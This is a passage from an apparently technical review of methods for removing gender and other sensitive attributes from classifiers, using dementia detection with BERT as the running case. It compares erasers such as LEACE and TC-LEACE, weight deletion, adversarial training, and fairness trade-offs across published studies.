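Profiles worked about as well as labels for country and reputation but lowered accuracy somewhat more. On Stack Overflow, accuracy fell from 67.4% to 65.1% with profiles and to 66.8% with labels. For gender, the results were weaker and varied by site. On Super User, removing random directions helped almost as much as using the profiles. On Mathematics, the profiles halved a small gap, from 2.8 to 1.4 points, while random directions left it unchanged. On Stack Overflow, the profiles widened a negligible gap from 0.3 to 1.5 points. A clinic would also need a second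 text about each speaker that reveals gender but not dementia.

### Folding a linear eraser into the head

Erasing a representation and editing parameters can amount to the same thing. A linear eraser has the form $r(x)=Ax+b$, and a linear head multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and adds constants $k$. Together they compute

$$W(Ax+b)+k=(WA)x+(Wb+k)$$

A clinic can therefore discard the eraser, replace the head's weights with $WA$ and its constants with $Wb+k$, and get exactly the same prediction for every text. In BERT, this edits the same 1,536 weights as the original Confounder Filter. This replacement works for LEACE, SPLINCE, iterative nullspace projection and LEOPARD, whose projection is linear although its training objective is not. Obliviator and the autoencoder use nonlinear networks, so a clinic has to keep those networks as separate parts.

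Like adversarial training and adapters, this kind of editing can subtract one feature from another, which deletion can't. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the head's dementia score is the first number, $x_1$, so its weights are (1, 0). After LEACE, the score is $0.5x_1-x_2$, equivalent to weights of (0.5, −1).

Folding gives the same predictions but less privacy, because the model still computes the original representation, and a probe can predict gender from it as easily as before. This doesn't matter for a clinic that releases only its predictions, but a clinic that shares the representations has to apply the eraser to them directly.

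## Can the attribute's parameters be separated from the task's?

Deletion can remove gender information without harming dementia detection only if the model uses largely different weights for the two. Zeroing a weight used for both also removes some of the model's ability to detect dementia.

Two sets of weights can be separate in location, meaning they share few weights, or in function, meaning that deleting one set leaves the task that relies on the other intact. A clinic needs functional separation, but most of the evidence is about location.

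### Small corrections, often in particular layers

The best evidence for separation comes from ModDiffy, which hid attributes by changing at most 1% of BERT's weights. For corrections trained alongside the model, Hauzenberger and colleagues report the share of weights changed in each part of it:

| Attribute and data | Whole model | Layer 12 | Layer 11 | Layer 10 | Layers 5–9, average | Layers 1–4, average | Embeddings |
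|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, tweets | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Age, tweets | 1.00% | 7.00% | 3.59% | 1.76% | 0.25% | 0.27% | 0.04% |
| Gender, biographies | 0.27% | 0.26% | 0.30% | 0.33% | 0.26% | 0.46% | 0.05% |
| Dialect, abusive tweets | 0.18% | 0.92% | 0.52% | 0.30% | 0.13% | 0.07% | 0.03% |

The top three layers contain about 84% of the layer changes for age and 65% of those for dialect. For gender in biographies, the changes are more common in the lower layers, with 46% in the first four. But for gender in tweets, the largest share is in layer 12, so the location depends on the data and the task as well as the attribute.

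These figures show where changing the weights is enough to hide an attribute, but the model may store the attribute elsewhere. A few changes near the top can block information that the whole network helped to compute. ModDiffy also tunes the size of each change using a loss that protects the task, so zeroing the same weights might not work.

The locations aren't unique either. Hauzenberger and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds and found largely different subnetworks each time. If gender information were stored in one particular set of 11,000 BERT weights, the runs should have converged on it. Apparently many small sets will work, so the method can provide a compact correction but not a definitive list of the gender weights.

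Zhang and colleagues provide similar evidence that the attribute's parameters can be separated from the task's. By learning masks over BERT's pretrained weights, they found a subnetwork that detects toxicity and reveals little about race. But ordinary fine-tuning doesn't select for such a subnetwork.

*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) found that fine-tuning substantially reduced the gender information in every encoder tested, and takes this as a sign that bias may become concentrated in the classification layer. If so, a clinic would have to edit only 1,536 weights. The dementia results don't fit this explanation, because deleting weights in that layer alone had too little effect. Fine-tuning also doesn't always reduce the information. On Zhang and colleagues' skewed toxicity data, it made race easier for a probe to recover. The effect of fine-tuning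 may depend on whether the attribute helps predict the label during training.

### How much overlap would chance produce?

Sheng and colleagues looked for entanglement, meaning that the same weights serve both gender and dementia. In each matrix, they listed the 15% of weights that changed most in the dementia model and the 15% that changed most in the gender model. They compared the two lists, $U$ and $V$, with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights on both lists by the number on at least one:

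$$J(U,V)=\frac{|U\cap V|}{|U\cup V|}$$

In the lower layers, the lists were most alike in the attention matrices, especially $W_V$ and $W_O$. In the higher layers, they became more alike in the feed-forward matrices, with a jump at layer 12. The pattern was similar at other values of α. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the model stores information throughout the network and that the storage location changes from layer to layer.

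The index expected by chance is not reported. If two lists of equal length share a fraction $s$ of their entries, the index is $s/(2-s)$. Two unrelated lists that each contain 15% of the parameters would share about 15% of their entries, which gives 0.15/1.85, or about 0.08. An index of 0.20 would mean that the lists share a third of their entries, and 0.50 would mean two thirds.

A BERT attention matrix has about 590,000 weights, so the index would vary very little from 0.08 by chance, and any value visibly above that reflects a real relation between the lists. That relation may have nothing to do with gender and dementia, because some weights may change a lot whatever the label is. Both models start from the same pretrained weights and use the same optimiser, and the gender model trains on healthy speakers, who also make up half of the dementia model's training set.

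To test this, Sheng and colleagues could fine-tune a third copy of BERT on an irrelevant label, such as whether a transcript's file number is odd or even. If that model's list overlapped with the dementia list as much as the gender list does, the overlap would not be evidence of anything specific to gender. They could also compare two dementia models trained with different seeds. If their lists had an overlap index of only 0.25, then the 0.20 between dementia and gender would be close to the maximum.

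Another clue comes from the Dual Filter's difference mask, which contains the weights on the gender list that are not on the dementia list. If each list contains a share $k$ of all weights and the rankings are unrelated, the mask contains $k(1-k)$ of the model's weights, which is largest at $k$ = 50%. Sheng and colleagues found that the mask was largest at around 40%, so the two rankings are probably related, although there is a mundane explanation for this.

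About a fifth of BERT's weights are token embeddings, and most of the 30,000 vocabulary entries can hardly occur in a few hundred transcripts. The embeddings of absent words get no gradient from either label, so they barely move in either model and end up at the bottom of both rankings. If the other 80% of weights have unrelated rankings, the difference mask's share of the model is

$$k-\frac{k^2}{0.8}$$

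which is largest at exactly $k$ = 40%. The observed peak is therefore what one would expect even if no weight had a special role in both tasks. It doesn't rule out entanglement, but it can't serve as evidence for it. The Jaccard analysis of the attention and feed-forward matrices avoids this problem because it compares weights within each matrix.

### Bias that changes with the context

An attribute's parameters may differ from one use of the model to another, even if they are separate from the task's. *Breaking Down Bias* (Ma, Salinas and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general chat model. The model was asked what to offer for a product such as a car or a piano, and only the seller's name was changed. Averaged over ten products, the prices it suggested were 0.59 standard deviations higher for sellers with names associated with white people than for those with names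 associated with Black people.

To find neurons to delete, Ma and colleagues scored each one by its activity multiplied by its outgoing weights. They selected neurons that were in the top 40% for Black names but not in the top 35% for white names, a rule much like the Dual Filter's difference mask. They scored attention heads by how strongly later words attended to the name. They then chose components in three ways: from the prompt under test, from those that the other nine products had in common, or from those common to nine prompts about services, activities and finance. The table gives the average bias that remained on the ten products, where a negative number means lower offers to Black sellers:

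| Deleted components | Chosen from the same prompt | Common to the other nine products | Common to the nine prompts on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.59 | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| Neurons | +0.07 | −0.20 | −0.37 |
| Attention heads | −0.17 | −0.31 | −0.57 |

Deleting neurons worked better than deleting heads in every comparison, and both worked less well the more the contexts differed. At least 98% of answers stayed within the original range of prices. This is a narrow test of damage, since a model could pass it and still be worse at everything else.

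Ma and colleagues describe the result as a failure to transfer from financial decisions to commercial transactions, where bias fell by only about 40%. But the neurons deleted to get that figure had to qualify in all nine prompts, so they were not chosen from finance alone. This rule also leaves the fewest neurons to delete, so part of the weaker effect may come from deleting less. A fair comparison would delete the same number each time.

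They also compared the neurons selected for the products with those selected for the other prompts, and found an overlap of 12% to 16%. Because of the gap between the two thresholds, every set contains at least 5% of the neurons. If names made no difference, a set would contain just the neurons ranked between 35% and 40% for everyone. Chance overlap is therefore at least 5%, and neurons that consistently rank in the middle would raise it, so the observed overlap is weak evidence for a shared core of racial bias.

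Ma and colleagues conclude that racial bias is partly a general concept in the model and partly specific to each context. They argue that the companies deploying a model are better placed to correct it than its developer, and that legal liability should reflect this. The finding is less discouraging for a dementia classifier, because it has only one task and a clinic can choose the weights for that task. But the finding also suggests that a mask made from descriptions of a picture may work less well on interviews, which Sheng and colleagues did not test.

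### Gender masks and impairment masks

A more direct test is to delete the neurons for one decision and see whether the other decision changes. Zhao, Sun and colleagues did this in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (October 2026), using models that accept recorded speech as well as text. The recordings came from the Pittsburgh Corpus, which the dementia study also used, and from a newer collection. The models were not fine-tuned for the task, but were prompted to choose between "cognitively healthy" and "cognitively impaired".

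Zhao and colleagues selected the 0.5% of feed-forward neurons whose activity differed most between the two groups, using 15 recordings per group that the model had classified correctly and confidently. Each neuron went into the mask for the group in which it was active more often. They set the neurons in one mask to zero and compared the effect with that of 20 random masks with the same number of neurons in each layer. Seven of the 24 masks changed impairment decisions more than the random masks did. Zeroing one of them made Kimi-Audio flag 88% of the healthy speakers it had classified correctly, compared with 16% for random masks.

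They made gender masks in the same way and tested each kind of mask on the other decision. The effect is the change in log-odds, because the models were so certain of a speaker's gender that their probabilities hardly moved. These are some of the results:

| Model and input | Mask | Decision tested | Effect | Average for random masks | Clearly above random? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio, speech and transcript | Healthy | Gender | 0.21 | 0.22 | No |
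| Qwen3-Omni, speech and transcript | Impaired | Gender | 1.61 | 0.48 | Yes |
| Qwen3-Omni, speech and transcript | Male | Impairment | 0.87 | 0.65 | No |
| Kimi-Audio, speech and transcript | Male | Impairment | 0.89 | 0.40 | Yes |
| MiniCPM-o, speech and transcript | Male | Impairment | 1.95 | 0.47 | Yes |

Five of the seven impairment masks had no more effect on gender decisions than random masks did, and nine of the twelve gender masks had no more effect on impairment decisions. This is decent evidence that the two decisions are often separable, but the exceptions can be large. In MiniCPM-o, the male mask affected impairment decisions about three quarters as much as the impairment mask did (1.95 against 2.63).

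Most gender and impairment masks shared few neurons, even where one mask affected the other decision. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two signals interact later, when the model forms its answer. Low overlap therefore does not guarantee that deleting one set of neurons will spare the other task. Their study also gives reference points for overlap, which the dementia analysis lacks. Random masks of this size would have a Jaccard index of 0.002 to 0.008, while masks for the same group, selected from different kinds of input, had indices of 0.19 to 0.57.

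Even where the masks are separate, deletion may not remove the attribute's information. Zhao and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect impairment from the activity of the selected neurons. The classifiers had a 92% to 97% chance of ranking an impaired speaker above a healthy one, but classifiers trained on random neurons did nearly as well. A small set of neurons strongly influenced the model's decision, but information about impairment was available almost everywhere in the model. If gender works the same way, deleting the most influential neurons could change how a model uses gender but leave gender easy for a probe to recover.

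For the four strongest masks, the same constant added to every speaker's log-odds accounted for 61% to 91% of the squared change. The deletion mostly moved all speakers towards the same answer and left their ranking largely intact. The same may have happened in the dementia experiments.

Conditions for separation were also favourable in these models, because gender was nearly unrelated to diagnosis in the recordings and the models had not been trained on skewed examples. A BERT classifier fine-tuned at α = 3 can use the attribute to predict the task label, so its parameters for the two may well be more entangled.

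### Can deleted information come back?

Deletion might last only until the next round of training. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned small transformers to recognise names of people, places and organisations. They then zeroed the half of each model's neurons that responded most distinctively to place names, and trained the model again on the same task. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, these are the F1 scores for recognising names of all kinds:

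| Stage | F1 |
|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.937 |
| After deletion | 0.034 |
| After 2 more passes through the data | 0.915 |
| After 8 more passes | 0.928 |

The concept partly moved to earlier layers, and the neurons that came to represent it had often responded to similar words before. They kept some of their old meaning, so retraining may increase entanglement by making the same neuron represent several concepts.

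The experiment shows that a network has spare capacity to relearn a concept when training rewards it. Training rewarded recognising place names directly, because that was part of the task. In a dementia classifier, the reward for using gender depends on the training data. If a clinic deletes gender weights and then continues training on transcripts in which most people with dementia are women, gender is as useful a shortcut as before, and the model will probably learn it again. With balanced data, the model gains little from using gender. The methods of Wang and colleagues and of Sheng and colleagues involve no training after deletion, so the risk arises when a clinic later retrains its classifier to update it or recover lost accuracy.

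Lo and colleagues also give a reason to doubt such rankings. In DistilGPT2, the neurons that responded most to place names were less important to the task than random ones. Zeroing them lowered F1 from 0.434 to 0.385, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

A network can also compensate for a removed part without any training. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) found that when they removed the output of one attention layer in a language model, a later attention layer made up for part of the loss. They also found late feed-forward layers that lower the probability of whichever word the model favours. These layers lower it less if an earlier part of the network stops supporting that word.

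A made-up example shows how this can mislead. Two components each add 3 to a score, and a later one subtracts half of the total, leaving 3. Deleting one of the first two lowers the total before subtraction to 3 and the final score to 1.5. The score falls by only 1.5, although the deleted component added 3.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of compensation for single attention heads across ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied from prompt to prompt. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that deletion can therefore make a component look less important than it is and misrepresent its role.

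Compensation could also explain the dementia result in which deleting weights that had changed a lot for both labels hardly reduced AUPRC. Those weights may have mattered for dementia, with other weights making up for their loss. The studies of compensation used models that predict words, and nobody has shown the effect in a fine-tuned BERT classifier. Still, the possibility makes a small loss after deletion weak evidence that the attribute's parameters are separate from the task's.

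### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies deletes the task's weights and the attribute's weights in turn from a fine-tuned text classifier and measures how each deletion affects both the task and the attribute. This experiment would need data from far more people than DementiaBank has. The 25,880 hospital records in the toolkit by Tan and colleagues would be a reasonable choice, with sex as the attribute.

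The researchers would fine-tune separate copies of BERT on the task, on sex and on an irrelevant label, using several random seeds for each. They would make a mask from each set of weight changes and apply the masks one at a time to the task model. As a control, they would use random masks with the same number of weights in every matrix.

After each deletion, they would measure task performance separately among women and among men. Sex can't help to rank people of the same sex, so this score isolates the model's use of genuine signs of the condition. They would also train a new probe to predict sex among people with the same task label, so that task information can't help the probe. The possible outcomes, compared with random deletion, are:

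| If the weights are | Deleting the sex mask | Deleting the task mask |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Lowers only the probe's score | Lowers only task performance |
| Entangled | Lowers both | Lowers both |
| Poorly ranked by their changes | Does no more than random deletion | Does no more than random deletion |

Running the experiment at both α = 1 and α = 3 would show whether confounding causes the entanglement. If the masks separate the two functions at α = 1 but not at α = 3, deletion works best when confounding is weaker and there is less need for it. Finally, the researchers would continue training the edited models on balanced and on skewed data, then repeat the probe. If sex becomes detectable again only after training on skewed data, a clinic could safely update its classifier as long as it balances the new examples first.

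## Does hiding the attribute make decisions fairer?

Studies of adapters and erasure mostly measure leakage, while Sheng and colleagues measured gaps in the dementia model's predictions and didn't train a probe. These results are hard to compare because a model can have low leakage and large gaps, or the reverse.

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers. The first rises with signs of dementia, equally for women and men. The second is 1 for women and 0 for men. A classification head with weights (1, 0) ignores the second number and treats both groups alike, but a probe can still recover gender perfectly from the representation.

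For the opposite case, suppose the representation is a single number, 0 or 1, and the head flags everyone with a 1. The test set has 100 women and 100 men, and half of each group has dementia:

| | Flagged, with dementia | Flagged, healthy | Flagged in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Men | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50 of 100 |

Half of each group has a 1, so no probe can predict gender better than chance, and the parity gap is zero. But the false positive rate is 10% for women and 40% for men, because the model relies on wording that is a better sign of dementia in women than in men.

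### Experiments on leakage and outcomes

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, compared leakage and outcome gaps across eight training methods. They used tweets labelled for sentiment, with the author's dialect as the attribute, and biographies labelled with a profession, with gender as the attribute. The text encoders were frozen, with trainable layers on top. The gap in this table is the typical difference between groups in true positive rate, in percentage points:

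| Method | Leakage, tweets | Gap, tweets | Leakage, biographies | Gap, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 86.7% | 14.4 | 97.6% | 11.4 |
| Three adversaries | 78.8% | 9.6 | 88.6% | 9.4 |
| FairBatch (adjusts how often each group is sampled) | 88.4% | 9.4 | 98.0% | 10.5 |
| Gate (receives the attribute as an input) | 100.0% | 9.9 | 100.0% | 9.6 |
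| Contrastive training (mixes the groups' representations) | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |

Gate leaves all the attribute information recoverable by design, yet its fairness gaps are among the smallest. Contrastive training hides the attribute best, but its gap on the biographies is slightly larger than that of ordinary training.

Shen and colleagues also report correlations of 0.072 and −0.222 between hiding the attribute and fair outcomes, but these are weaker evidence than the individual cases. They fitted a normal distribution to five runs of each method, then calculated the correlations from 20,000 random points per group of methods. These points add no information beyond the original runs. The correlations also depend on which methods they included, and they included Gate because they expected it to have high leakage and small gaps.

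A model with small gaps but high leakage can be fragile. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict professions from biographies, using several versions of the training data. They then froze the encoder and retrained only the classification layer on the original, biased data. They measured bias as the correlation between a profession's share of women and how much better the model identifies that profession for women than for men. Their leakage score is based on how much a probe can compress the gender labels, and it is higher when gender is easier to extract.

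| Training data | Leakage score | Bias | Bias after retraining the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by leaving out examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Leaving out examples more than halved the bias but left gender nearly as easy to extract, and most of the bias returned when the classification layer was replaced. Removing gendered words made gender hardest to extract but hardly reduced the bias. Orgad and colleagues also trained only a classification layer on the smaller balanced dataset, keeping the encoder frozen from the start. Bias was only 0.15, although the encoder's representations had not changed.

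The same could be true of the Dual Filter. This may not matter to a clinic that only uses the finished dementia classifier, but a clinic that later trains a new head on the edited encoder could bring back the bias. Without a probe, we can't tell how likely this is.

The link between leakage and outcomes also varies by task. When Orgad and colleagues trained models to work out which person a pronoun refers to, leakage explained 82% of the variation in one measure of bias. For the profession models, it explained 5% of the variation in the measure above, and 30% after they retrained the head. The models for each task came from only four training strategies, so much of the 82% may reflect differences between a few clusters of models.

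*On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) shows that a language model's associations between groups and value-laden words can be independent of how well it performs for each group. However, *The Birth of Bias* (2022) found that manipulating gender bias in the input embeddings of an older type of language model changed its bias on a later task. These findings are compatible, because removing information about an attribute can affect decisions only if later parts of the model use that information.

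### Why equal averages produce unequal errors

He and colleagues prove that when the condition is more common in one group, a linear score that detects the condition can't have the same average in both groups both overall and within each diagnosis.

The simplest case takes a few lines. Suppose that a dementia score is on average $t$ higher for people with dementia and $g$ higher for women. Let $c$ be the average for healthy men, and let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_m$ be the shares of women and men with dementia. The averages are

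$$\text{women: } c+g+t\pi_w\qquad\qquad\text{men: } c+t\pi_m$$

LEACE makes these averages equal on the data used to fit it, which requires

$$g=-t(\pi_w-\pi_m)=-t\beta$$

where $\beta$ is the difference in dementia rates. Equal averages within each diagnosis require $g=0$. Both conditions can hold only if $\beta=0$, so that the rates are the same, or $t=0$, so that the average score doesn't change with dementia.

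With α = 3, the rates are again 75% and 25%, so $\beta=0.5$ and $g=-t/2$. If $t=1$ and healthy men average 0, the averages are:

| | Healthy | With dementia | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Men | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

Women score half a task gap below men, both among healthy people and among those with dementia. The corrected model underestimates dementia in women, whereas the original overestimated it.

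If dementia raises women's and men's scores by different amounts, $t_w$ and $t_m$, the condition becomes $g=t_m\pi_m-t_w\pi_w$. Healthy women and men could then have the same average score only if dementia raised women's scores by a third as much as men's. In that case, the model would miss many more women with dementia.

Nonlinear erasers such as Obliviator face the same problem. He and colleagues prove that if a representation is fully independent of gender, no score computed from it can be informative about dementia and also independent of gender within each diagnosis. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, extend the result to partial removal. For yes-or-no decisions, their bound says that in each group

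$$\beta\times|\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}|\;\le\;\text{parity gap}+\text{error gap}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and the error gap is the larger of the two differences in these rates between groups. A classifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% for both women and men has no error gap. With $\beta=0.5$, its parity gap must be at least 0.30. It is exactly 0.30, because the classifier flags 65% of the women and 35% of the men.

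### How over-correction looks in a test

Suppose the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every group, and dementia raises them by 1.5 standard deviations. Over-correction at α = 3 then lowers women's scores by 0.75 standard deviations. If the threshold for flagging is halfway between the average scores of healthy men and men with dementia, the model flags 23% of healthy men but 7% of healthy women. Among people with dementia, it detects 77% of men but only 50% of women.

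Overall performance can hide this. The next table gives the probability that the model ranks a random person with dementia above a random healthy person. The values follow from a formula by He and colleagues for pairs of people from different groups:

| α in the test data | No gender effect ($g=0$) | Over-corrected ($g=-t/2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 3, as in training | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
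| 1/3 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

When the correlation is reversed, the over-corrected model does better than the unbiased one because it gives women lower scores, and women in this test set have less dementia. Sheng and colleagues test at the reciprocal of the training α, so over-correction can raise their AUPRC results. They also report the false positive gap as an absolute value, so a gap of 0.03 could mean slightly more false alarms for women or for men. A clinic should keep the sign of the gap and test at several values of α.

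Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, tested the theory on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They strengthened the association between attribute and label by removing half the positive examples from the group with fewer of them. They then hid the attribute either across the whole dataset or separately among people with the same label, using the method that hid it best. Results for three tasks are below. The probe and task scores are probabilities of correct ranking, so 0.5 is chance.

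| Data | What the method hides | Probe | Error gap | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | Nothing | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| | Attribute overall | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| | Attribute within each label | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Adult (income) | Nothing | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| | Attribute overall | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| | Attribute within each label | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | Nothing | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
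| | Attribute overall | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| | Attribute within each label | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.83 |

Hiding the attribute across all labels together widened the error gap between groups in four of the seven tasks and narrowed it in three, including both X-ray tasks. Hiding it within each label narrowed the gap in every task but one, where one of the groups was very small.

The X-ray results are consistent with the theory because the removal was incomplete. A model that relies too heavily on sex becomes fairer as information about sex is removed, and over-corrects only if too much is removed. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found benefits from hiding attributes because their methods didn't fully hide them. *FairNVT* (2026), a method that adds noise to the sensitive part of an image transformer's representation, may be an example. The paper acknowledges that equalized odds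 would require independence within each label, which the method doesn't enforce, but reports smaller within-label gaps in practice.

### What follows for each method

Any method that tries to hide gender across a skewed dataset risks over-correction, including LEACE, SPLINCE, the nonlinear erasers, and adversarial training, whether it changes the whole model or only a module. SPLINCE protects the task signal, but He and colleagues show that this forces it to leave gender differences within at least one diagnosis. Adversarial training rarely hides gender completely, so its result may lie anywhere between the original bias and the opposite one. A stronger adversary scores better on leakage but could make the errors less equal.

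Fitting the eraser or adversary on a sample in which dementia is equally common among women and men makes $\beta$ zero and removes the pressure to over-correct. This doesn't guarantee equal treatment within each diagnosis, because a higher average for women with dementia could cancel out a lower average for healthy women.

The Dual Filter avoids the problem differently. Because its gender model learns only from healthy speakers, the filter targets weights that distinguish women from men with the same diagnosis. That difference is a better target than overall leakage when the data are skewed. But the filter doesn't set the difference to zero, and deleting weights could overshoot. The gender model also learns nothing from people with dementia, and Sheng and colleagues don't report whether the edited model detects dementia equally often in both genders.

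Targeting differences within each diagnosis also suits confounding shift, because a change in disease rates alone affects the parity gap but not the error rates. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal rates and tested them at increasingly unequal rates. The parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19 in the models that hid the attribute overall, while the error gap stayed small in the models that hid it within each label, going from 0.05 to 0.03. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no fixed representation can guarantee a zero parity gap for every classifier built on it and every possible population.

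### TC-LEACE: erasing within each diagnosis

He and colleagues propose Task-Conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE. It uses the LEACE formula but removes up to two directions instead of one, the first separating the groups among people with the condition and the second separating them among people without it. This makes the groups' averages equal within each diagnosis but lets their overall averages differ as much as the disease rates imply. Fitting it requires each person's gender and diagnosis, but the same transformation then works for everyone, so the clinic doesn't need to know either for a new patient.

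The main test used 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The two are strongly associated: about 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one showed a collapsed lung, so $\beta$ is about 0.77. The aim was to protect privacy when hospitals share image representations, but the mathematics is the same as for gender. All figures are probabilities of correct ranking:

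| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Guessing the tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Guessing the tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the performance that the linear classifier lost with LEACE, with about the same leakage among patients with the same diagnosis. After LEACE, collapsed lungs were harder to detect in patients with a tube than in those without one, as expected from the derivation.

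The last row of the table shows that, after LEACE, the representation still reveals information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis gives. An ordinary leakage test would have favoured LEACE, since 0.804 is lower than 0.857. An auditor could miss the remaining leakage because 0.804 is also lower than the 0.886 achievable by guessing the tube from the diagnosis alone. Another method, which subtracts the part of each representation that the attribute predicts, increased leakage within a diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 for a neural network probe, compared with no correction.

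The second test used CelebA, a collection of face photographs, with 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. With a linear classifier, LEACE lowered the ranking score by 0.011 to 0.014 through its effect on comparisons between people from different groups. TC-LEACE reduced this loss to between 0.004 and 0.007. The benefit came from the third of pairs with the strongest associations, and TC-LEACE was very slightly worse than LEACE on the weakest third. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Neither eraser greatly reduced leakage to neural networks, and LEACE left at least 91% of the leakage within labels.

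TC-LEACE would be hard to use on DementiaBank because it has to estimate the gender direction among healthy speakers from only 57 women and 41 men, in a 768-dimensional representation. The radiograph data were similarly limited, with only about 100 images per fitting set that showed a tube but no collapsed lung. For these patients, a linear probe found the tube slightly more easily after TC-LEACE than after LEACE. With so little data, balancing the training set may be safer.

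### Which kind of fairness a clinic should want

Low leakage makes the most sense as a goal when a clinic shares its representations or expects others to reuse its encoder, because the clinic can't check the decisions others make. Even then, overall leakage is the wrong measure if dementia is more common in one gender, because any representation useful for diagnosis also reveals something about gender. He et al. argue that the clinic should hide any gender information beyond what the diagnosis reveals.

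Equal outcomes, or a small parity gap, are easier to defend when the labels may be unfair. If doctors have underdiagnosed men, a model with equal error rates on those diagnoses will reproduce the mistake, whereas a parity requirement doesn't depend on the labels. Matsui Smola and Smola suggest that equal selection rates may matter most in hiring. The drawback is clearer in medicine, where disease rates can differ between groups. If 75% of women and 25% of men have dementia, a model that flags both groups equally often will have error rates for the two groups that add up to at least 50%, according to a bound that Parikh and colleagues cite.

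When error rates are equal across genders, predictions can still reflect a real difference in disease rates, and healthy people face the same risk of a false alarm whatever their gender. But a method can equalise errors by making the model worse for the group it worked better for. Also, if women in the data tend to have more advanced dementia than men, hiding gender among people with the same diagnosis hides some of the difference in severity.

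A deeper objection is that the same result will imply a different chance of dementia for women and men. If 75% of women and 25% of men have dementia, and the TPR is 80% and the FPR 20% in both groups, a flagged woman has a 92% chance of having dementia and a flagged man 57%. A similar conflict arose over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer replied that people with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. When the groups' true rates differ, an imperfect score cannot have equal error rates in both groups and also imply the same risk for everyone who receives it.

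Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that dementia incidence differs between women and men, but argue that a speech-based model's predictions should not depend on gender. Critics can reply that ignoring a real risk factor makes the predictions less accurate. The two positions are compatible if doctors treat the model's output like a laboratory test result. A test with these error rates multiplies the odds of dementia by 0.80/0.20 = 4 for anyone it flags. A doctor can multiply the local odds, 3 to 1 for women and 1 to 3 for men in this example, by 4 and get the same 92% and 57%.

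Keeping the rates outside the model makes them easy to replace. If the 75% and 25% came from how a study recruited its volunteers, and half of each gender at the clinic has dementia, the doctor starts from even odds and calculates an 80% chance of dementia for everyone the test flags.

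## Which method costs the least accuracy? The direct comparisons

The measured cost of removing an attribute depends as much on the test data as on the method. Take two dementia classifiers trained at α = 3, both with scores that dementia raises by 1.5 standard deviations. One makes the best use of gender that the training data allow. The other ignores gender completely and is otherwise identical. If half of the test set are women and half of all people in it have dementia, their accuracies are:

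| α in the test data | Uses gender | Ignores gender | Apparent effect of removing gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82% | 77% | −5 points |
| 1 | 72% | 77% | +5 points |
| 1/3 | 61% | 77% | +16 points |

A flawless correction therefore lowers measured accuracy on data that resemble the training set and raises it a lot on reversed data. The published comparisons use different test data, so a one-point loss in accuracy can mean quite different things in different studies.

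### Learned masks and an adversary

Zhang and colleagues come closest to directly comparing deletion with adversarial training, although their masks select from BERT's pretrained weights instead of correcting a fine-tuned model. They trained each method on the same skewed tweets and tested it on balanced data. They also trained the probe on balanced data, so it could not predict race from a tweet's toxicity.

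The adversarially trained model classified toxicity with 70.2% accuracy, and the probe recovered race 67.0% of the time. Masking weights gave 70.4% and 59.8%, and masking neurons gave 71.4% and 63.5%.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison on film reviews, with genre in place of a sensitive attribute. In the training set, 85% of the drama reviews and 15% of the horror reviews were positive. Masking weights did better than using an adversary on both measures. The masked models were also more accurate than the others on the combination of genre and sentiment that each model handled worst.

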